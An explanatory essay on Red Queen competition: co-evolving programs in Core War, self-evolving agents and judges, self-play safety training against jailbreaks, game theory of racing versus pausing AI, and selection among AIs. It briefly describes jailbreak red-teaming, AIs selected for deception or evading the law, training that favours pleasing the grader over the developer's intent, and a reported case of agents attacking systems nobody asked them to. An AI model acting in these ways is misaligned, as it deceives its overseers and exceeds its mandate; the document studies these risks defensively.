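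A program that beats its ancestors may still lack general ability, because the ancestors may all have had the same weaknesses. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) therefore separates progress against current opponents, past opponents and all possible opponents. Researchers cannot test a program against every possible opponent, but they can estimate this third kind of progress by using opponents from separate runs, which the program has never met. The distinction matters in practice because programs that evolved against an archive of past champions have lost to programs that evolved without one.

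The same study compared four methods of training simulated predator and prey robots. Early attempts to evolve competing robots had typically made some progress and then fallen into cycles. All four methods produced general progress in the long run, though at different speeds and with different numbers of setbacks. Three of them drew opponents from an archive of earlier robots. The fourth, which did best, evaluated robots against ten opponents and then checked the modified ones against all eighty before deciding which to keep. This discarded changes that helped only against the ten.

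Random opponents would also prevent a robot from specialising too narrowly. But they never improve, so robots trained against them don't learn to defeat strong ones. The opponents need to be both varied and improving.

### Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tried this with programs written by a language model. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. Its memory is a ring of typically 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. The warriors take turns executing instructions, and because nothing separates code from data, a warrior can overwrite its opponent's code or copy itself elsewhere. It wins by making its opponent crash while it keeps running.

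The algorithm starts with a single warrior and then works in rounds:

1. The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new warriors and modifies existing ones.
2. Each candidate fights in the simulated computer alongside the champions of earlier rounds.
3. The algorithm sorts candidates by how much memory they use and how many parallel processes they start, and keeps the best of each kind. This prevents the whole population from becoming variants of one idea.
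4. The best warrior becomes the new champion and joins the opponents for the next round.

Warriors are scored only relative to one another. A battle between N warriors has N points, spread evenly over its duration, and the warriors still running at each moment split that moment's points equally. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, it gets half a point and its opponent gets one and a half. The average score is always one point as long as at least one warrior is still running, so it cannot be used to tell whether warriors in general are improving. Kumar and colleagues therefore also tested champions against 317 human-written warriors that had not been used in training, and called the share that a champion beat or tied its generality.

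They first trained warriors against a single fixed opponent, and did this separately for 294 human-written opponents. For 96.3% of these opponents, at least one evolved warrior could win or tie. But a single evolved warrior could beat or tie only 27.9% of them on average, since most had learned how to beat one opponent. The evolved warriors were still far better than those the language model wrote without any evolution, which beat 1.7% on average.

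In the main experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran the full process from 96 different starting warriors. Average generality rose over the rounds, so the warriors made absolute progress, improving against opponents they had never met. One of the best beat about 80% of the human-written warriors.

They also varied how many past champions each new warrior had to face. Rock-paper-scissors cycles of three warriors were common when it faced only the latest champion, and there were 77% fewer when it faced ten. But average generality also rose when warriors faced only the latest champion. A lineage can therefore cycle in some respects while it improves in others, much as the parasite in the Belgian pond fluctuated in one trait and escalated in another.

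Kumar and colleagues also found that behaviour, measured by each warrior's scores against all the human-written opponents, became more alike across runs that had started from different warriors. The code did not converge, so different programs were arriving at similar behaviour. The researchers compare this to eyes evolving separately in insects and mammals. The effect was weak and visible only across many runs, and at the observed rate full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

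Change slowed over time within each run, partly because of the design. The newest champion is one of two opponents in the second round but only one of ten in the tenth, so the pressure to respond to it shrinks even if the game still has plenty of room for new strategies.

A more basic difference from Van Valen's race is that each new warrior faces old champions that never adapt. Kumar and colleagues suggest, as a next step, letting many warriors evolve at once. Their results are good evidence that a growing, varied set of opponents produces general skill, but weaker evidence about contests in which everyone changes at the same time.

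### When the judges evolve too

The rules of Core War determine which program wins. Many useful tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no such rules, so developers often use another program to judge the results. A fixed judge may have faults that the program being judged learns to exploit, but if the judge also changes, scores can rise only because the judge has become more lenient.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which programs and the judge that grades them both evolve. A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Practical versions make changes and keep those that do well in tests. In this system, the judge stays fixed for a period while possible replacements evolve alongside the programs. A replacement takes over only if it does better on a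 fixed set of cases with known answers, such as proofs graded by people. The system then erases the scores that depended on the old judge, because they are no longer comparable.

On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, the resulting coding agent solved 82.1% of tasks it had not seen during the search, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from a search with fixed evaluation. Both used the same underlying model at low reasoning effort. For scientific papers, the acceptance rate rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, but the reviewers were also AI systems, so this is weaker evidence that the papers were good. The coding result is an absolute gain, and the fixed cases keep the judges from drifting. In this respect the system is less like Van Valen's race than its name suggests, because his species have no fixed standard to meet.

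### Defences against yesterday's attacks

Security teams have a similar measurement problem, except that their opponents are people who choose their attacks after seeing the defence. Suppose a defence stops 19 of 20 known attacks. It scores 95% on a test that uses each attack equally often. An attacker who can try all 20 still gets in, and will then keep using the one that worked. The score was accurate for the test, but the defence has changed which attacks are worth using.

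Chatbot developers face a Red Queen race when they train models to refuse harmful requests, since users can disguise what they are asking for. The usual approach is to collect successful attacks and train the model to resist them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender and learns from both roles. A separate model judges the results. The defender also loses points for refusing harmless requests, because otherwise it could win by refusing everything.

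During training, the model that faced only fixed attacks looked better. It quickly became almost perfect at avoiding harmful answers and refused harmful requests more reliably than the jointly trained model, whose attacker kept changing. On separate tests the order was mostly reversed. These are the results for a version of the Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, where both training methods included some ordinary conversation to preserve the model's general usefulness:

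| Test | Original model | Fixed attacks | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Harmful answers, WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Harmful answers, DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

The first four rows show how often the model gave harmful answers to disguised requests, so lower is better. The last row uses harmless requests that look suspicious. Joint training did better on seven of the nine safety measures, though some of the differences are tiny, and slightly worse on both measures of willingness to answer harmless requests. A small part of the safety gain may therefore come from refusing more.

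The attackers also needed a changing opponent to keep their tactics varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, it came to use a single tactic in 86% of its attacks. An attacker trained jointly with its defender used several, none of them in more than 30% of its attacks. Training does little to push an attacker toward a second tactic while the first still works, and a defender trained against that attacker learns to stop only that tactic.

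Liu and colleagues support their method by proving that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither attacker nor defender can do better by changing only its own strategy, every answer is safe, at least according to the model that scores it. They assume that a plain refusal always scores zero. The defender can refuse everything, so at equilibrium it must average at least zero. If any request could still draw out a harmful answer, with a score below zero, the attacker would do better by switching to that request, so the two sides would not be at equilibrium.

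Training may never reach an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for each player to choose each move a third of the time, and a program that only learns to beat its last opponent will never find it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. Their jointly trained defender improved steadily while its attacker's success declined, so it did more than keep pace. But against an outside attack that plans over several turns of conversation, joint training lowered the attack's success rate only from 76% to 66% for the same Qwen model. The attacker and defender in training were also the same model, whereas a real attacker may have a stronger one.

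If an AI system breaks into a practice network that nobody is actively defending, it shows an absolute capability, and a later system that does so faster or more cheaply shows absolute progress. Neither result shows that attackers are pulling ahead of defenders, who may be able to use the same systems to find and fix weaknesses first. To measure the race itself, testers would have to give both sides the new systems and let each respond to the other.

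## The Red Queen argument in the debate over racing and pausing AI

People who argue about whether AI developers should slow down seldom mention the Red Queen. Envisioning's glossary entry *red queen effect* does apply the term to organisations racing to deploy more capable models. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) is instead about the agents and judges of the Red Queen Gödel Machine, and the blog post *The Red Queen Runs, The Red King Waits* (2025) is about humans and AI adapting to each other.

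The same reasoning is more familiar as a "race to the bottom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a company that cuts safety testing to release its product sooner. Its competitors then cut theirs to keep up. This is a Red Queen race because none of them gains on the others, though all end up investing less in safety than they would like.

### The case against pausing

Opponents of a pause treat the race as a reason to keep going. Their argument has five premises:

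1. A developer's position depends on how capable its AI is compared with its rivals'.
2. The rivals will not stop.
3. Whoever slows down falls behind.
4. Falling behind is worse than the risks of continuing.
5. Nobody can enforce an agreement to slow down.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a short version of the argument in September 2026, when he said that the United States can't pause because China won't, and that "if they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters" (reported by Axios in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has stated the fourth premise almost word for word. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people want. Dan Hendrycks, Eric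 Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had warned of this attitude, suggesting that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

The first four premises apply to a unilateral pause, where one developer or country slows down alone. They don't rule out a coordinated pause, because if everyone slows by the same amount, nobody falls behind. Rivals who won't stop alone might still stop in exchange for others stopping. Only the fifth premise rules this out, so it needs separate evidence. Bessent's remark that the Chinese won't pause doesn't show whether they would pause if the Americans did.

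### Two developers

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers below are illustrative, and A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing. Racing is better for A either way, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies' situation as one.

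Now suppose that racing is so dangerous that even a developer who races alone gets only 2. If B races, A should still race. But if B slows, A now does better by slowing too, so mutual slowing and mutual racing are both stable. A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to slow. If that probability is p, A gets 3p on average by slowing and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p by racing. So even if A cares only about its own payoff, it should slow if p is more than a half.

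In this second game, the belief that the other side will race is self-fulfilling. Arbel and Tokson worry about this cycle, in which each country's investment looks like a threat to the other, the other invests more in response, and each new round seems to confirm that the race is real.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller model of two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts. When the states fear a rival's lead more than a catastrophe, racing is the only stable outcome, and the temptation to race is greatest when neither is ahead. If losing control would be bad enough, mutual pausing is also stable, as in the second game above. If it would be worse still, both states pause whatever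 they expect of each other. In one range of cases, the leader pauses while the laggard races, because the laggard sees a chance to overtake.

A rough calculation indicates how bad losing control must be for a state to prefer a mutual pause to racing alone. Suppose two states are evenly matched, and a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −C. Suppose also that if both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win later, which is worth 0.5. A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, so if the chance of catastrophe is 15%, it can expect 0.85 − 0.15C. This is less than 0.5 once C exceeds about 2.3. A government that considers loss of control three times as bad as victory is good should therefore keep to a mutual pause, and anyone who expects loss of control to cause human extinction would put C far higher. But a high C is a much weaker reason to pause alone, because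 a rival who keeps racing still exposes everyone to the risk.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite polls, open letters and statements by scientists. But their model depends on how governments see that cost, and Bessent's remark suggests that his government still fears China more.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. If governments and companies behave similarly, the losing side is the most likely to break an agreement.

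### The premises in 2026

The ranking of the top models changes quickly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) that Google had taken first place. Three weeks later, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A company that stopped improving its models for a few months would have lost its place, as the third premise predicts. But companies that fall behind keep catching up, which weakens the claim that falling behind is a disaster.

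Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was about three months behind the best public closed models. That model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A unilateral American pause would therefore not immediately give China the lead, a point made in *stop ai now*, but the American lead wouldn't last long. If a rival is L months behind and keeps its pace while the leader slows to a fraction s of its former speed, the rival catches up after L/(1 − s) months. A leader three months ahead that halves its speed loses its lead in six months.

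This assumes that the rival's pace doesn't depend on the leader's. Arbel and Tokson think it does, because knowledge leaks. OpenAI said little about how it had built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release in September 2024 showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a reasoning model four months later. Anthropic has also accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. If followers depend on the leader, they will slow down somewhat when the leader does. They may still overtake it, as OpenAI overtook Google using the transformer, a design Google had published.

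#### Would rivals slow down together?

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios counted more than 1,200 signatories. They accept that competitive pressure prevents any company from slowing down alone, so they agree with the third premise and are asking the government to make the fifth one false.

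Connor Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. Martin adds that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations of over a trillion dollars, which gives them a strong reason not to slow down. A company that would slow down if others did has reason to call for a joint slowdown, but so does one that hopes to race ahead while the others slow, so we can't tell from these statements which kind of company each one is. Agreeing to inspections is better evidence that a company would slow down, because inspections make cheating harder.

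Amodei's position has changed over the year, though less than it may seem. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he doubted that anyone could persuade authoritarian states to stop. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He argued for slowing down now because AI had started to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

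By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei was proposing a law that would bar a much more capable model from helping to build its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". So he wants democracies to slow down only as much as their lead allows, and to protect that lead with export controls.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the lead is much too short for this. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years, and that getting that much time would require an agreement with China. He proposes that the United States pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious,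 and resume only if negotiations fail. This could work in the second game, because the pause gives China a reason to raise its estimate of p, but in the first game China would still do best to keep racing.

#### Enforcement and its critics

Enforcement doesn't have to be perfect. In the first game, suppose a developer who secretly races gets caught with probability q, early enough for the other to start racing as well. The cheat's expected payoff is then 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q, which is less than the 3 it would get by keeping the agreement if q is more than a third. Evaluators working inside the companies could plausibly catch cheats that often, but they would find it much harder to detect a secret project in an uncooperative country.

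A side that is cheated without knowing it also gets 0, less than the 1 it would have had in an open race. This is the main danger in AI arms control, and according to Axios, the Trump administration regards slowing down as a threat in itself. Evidence about China's intentions is thin. Amodei notes that the two governments agreed in the autumn to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But in September, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported that China was calling the slowdown proposal a "Cold War tactic".

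Others suspect that slowing down would favor the companies already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning it and objects to letting the industry police itself. A rule that slows everyone equally does preserve the leader's advantage. However, a waiting period for only the strongest models would hold back the leaders most and let others catch up, so who benefits depends largely on who writes the rule. Karpf's objection is compatible with slowing down, but it is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rule.

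### Selection among AIs and within training

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies evolutionary theory to the AIs themselves. It starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AIs meet all three, since companies build different ones, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever sells.

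Hendrycks then argues that the AIs that spread will tend to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread them at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The second AI has more options and will sometimes earn more, so other companies copy it. A few responsible developers can't prevent this if less responsible ones outcompete them.

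Lewontin's conditions imply that selection will happen, but not which traits it will favour. One of Hendrycks's own examples is Internet Explorer, which people abandoned partly because it was unstable and vulnerable to attack, so in that case the market selected for safety. Amodei claims that something similar happens among AI companies. He says that when new recruits tell Anthropic's rivals they chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, the rivals usually become more interested in that practice. But customers and recruits can only reward qualities they can observe. An AI that merely seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful, so the market could favour deception even if every customer wanted honesty.

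The economist Tyler Cowen replied to Hendrycks that the claim needs a formal model. Hendrycks does appeal to the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the level of the trait in each individual, w is the number of copies that individual leaves, and a bar denotes an average. The first term is selection, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second covers changes between an individual and its copies. The equation holds for any trait, so it can't show that selfishness spreads.

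If half of all AIs have weak constraints, for example, and companies make 1.1 copies of each of these for every copy of a strict one, the weakly constrained share rises from 50% to 52.4% in one generation. If companies also catch and withdraw one in ten of the weakly constrained AIs before copying the rest, the share falls to 49.7%. The direction depends on how much advantage misconduct brings and how often someone notices it. A model would have to add estimates of both, which Hendrycks does not give. Cowen's demand for a model is fair, but the lack of one is not evidence that the worry is wrong.

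A different kind of selection happens during training, before an AI reaches any market. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work across many tasks. One such strategy is seeking reward for its own sake, which could mean pleasing the grader instead of doing what the developer intended.

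*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation directly to training. The researchers trained a language model for 20 steps on school mathematics problems and tracked features of its internal activity. They prevented the model from changing how it represented any given answer, which made the second term of the equation zero. The equation then accurately described how the features changed, and features that had accompanied reward at the start were more likely to spread. A trait could therefore spread because it accompanies success, even if it doesn't contribute to it.

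This is roughly the kind of formal modelling Cowen asked for, but the competition is among one model's answers, whereas Hendrycks was writing about AIs competing in a market. A developer with no rivals would face the same selection in training. A pause wouldn't remove that selection, though it would give researchers more time to study it.

It is also unclear how often such training produces reward-seeking. Apollo and OpenAI found that reward-seeking increased during the training of one OpenAI model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model, but did not find the effect.

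### With or without a finish line

Unlike Van Valen's species, AI developers can, in principle, foresee where their contest is leading and make a treaty to end it. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" see the danger clearly, yet most of them presumably continued their work after signing. Even companies in the same country may need their government's help to agree on a slower pace, because some kinds of coordination between them are legally difficult, as Amodei notes.

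AI companies also make absolute progress while their relative positions barely change. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. A company's sales depend largely on how its models compare with its rivals', but the damage a misused or uncontrolled model could do depends much more on its absolute capabilities. The danger can therefore keep growing even if no company pulls ahead. This strengthens the case for slowing down together, since companies could give up some progress and still keep their relative positions. But a slowdown would also delay medical and scientific benefits, which come from absolute progress too.

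A Red Queen race has no end, but American officials often describe AI competition as a race that somebody will win. The White House's AI Action Plan compares it to the space race. Arbel and Tokson reply that AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon. Rivals copy each advance, so a military lead would last only if the leader used it to conquer or permanently disable the other side.

In May, Arbel and Tokson considered one possible exception, an AI that improves itself so quickly that nobody can catch up, but they expected diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent it. By September, Amodei was reporting that AI's role in building its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. His report makes the exception harder to dismiss, but it doesn't refute Arbel and Tokson, because rivals may speed up in the same way.

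An agreement is easier to sustain in an endless race, because each side can punish the other later. Suppose that A and B play the first game repeatedly, and that each slows down until the other races, then races in every later round. A developer who breaks the agreement gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. That leaves the developer worse off on average if the chance of another round is always more than one in three. If the first to cross a finish line wins for good, the threat of later punishment doesn't deter a developer who expects to win by racing.

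The case against pausing tends to assume both that the race is endless, so developers have to keep running, and that it has a finish line. Bessent's claim that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead makes sense only if there is a finish line. If there isn't, a country that loses the lead can regain it, and the fourth premise is weak. A finish line makes the premise stronger, but the prize is then a superintelligence that the winner may be unable to control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.
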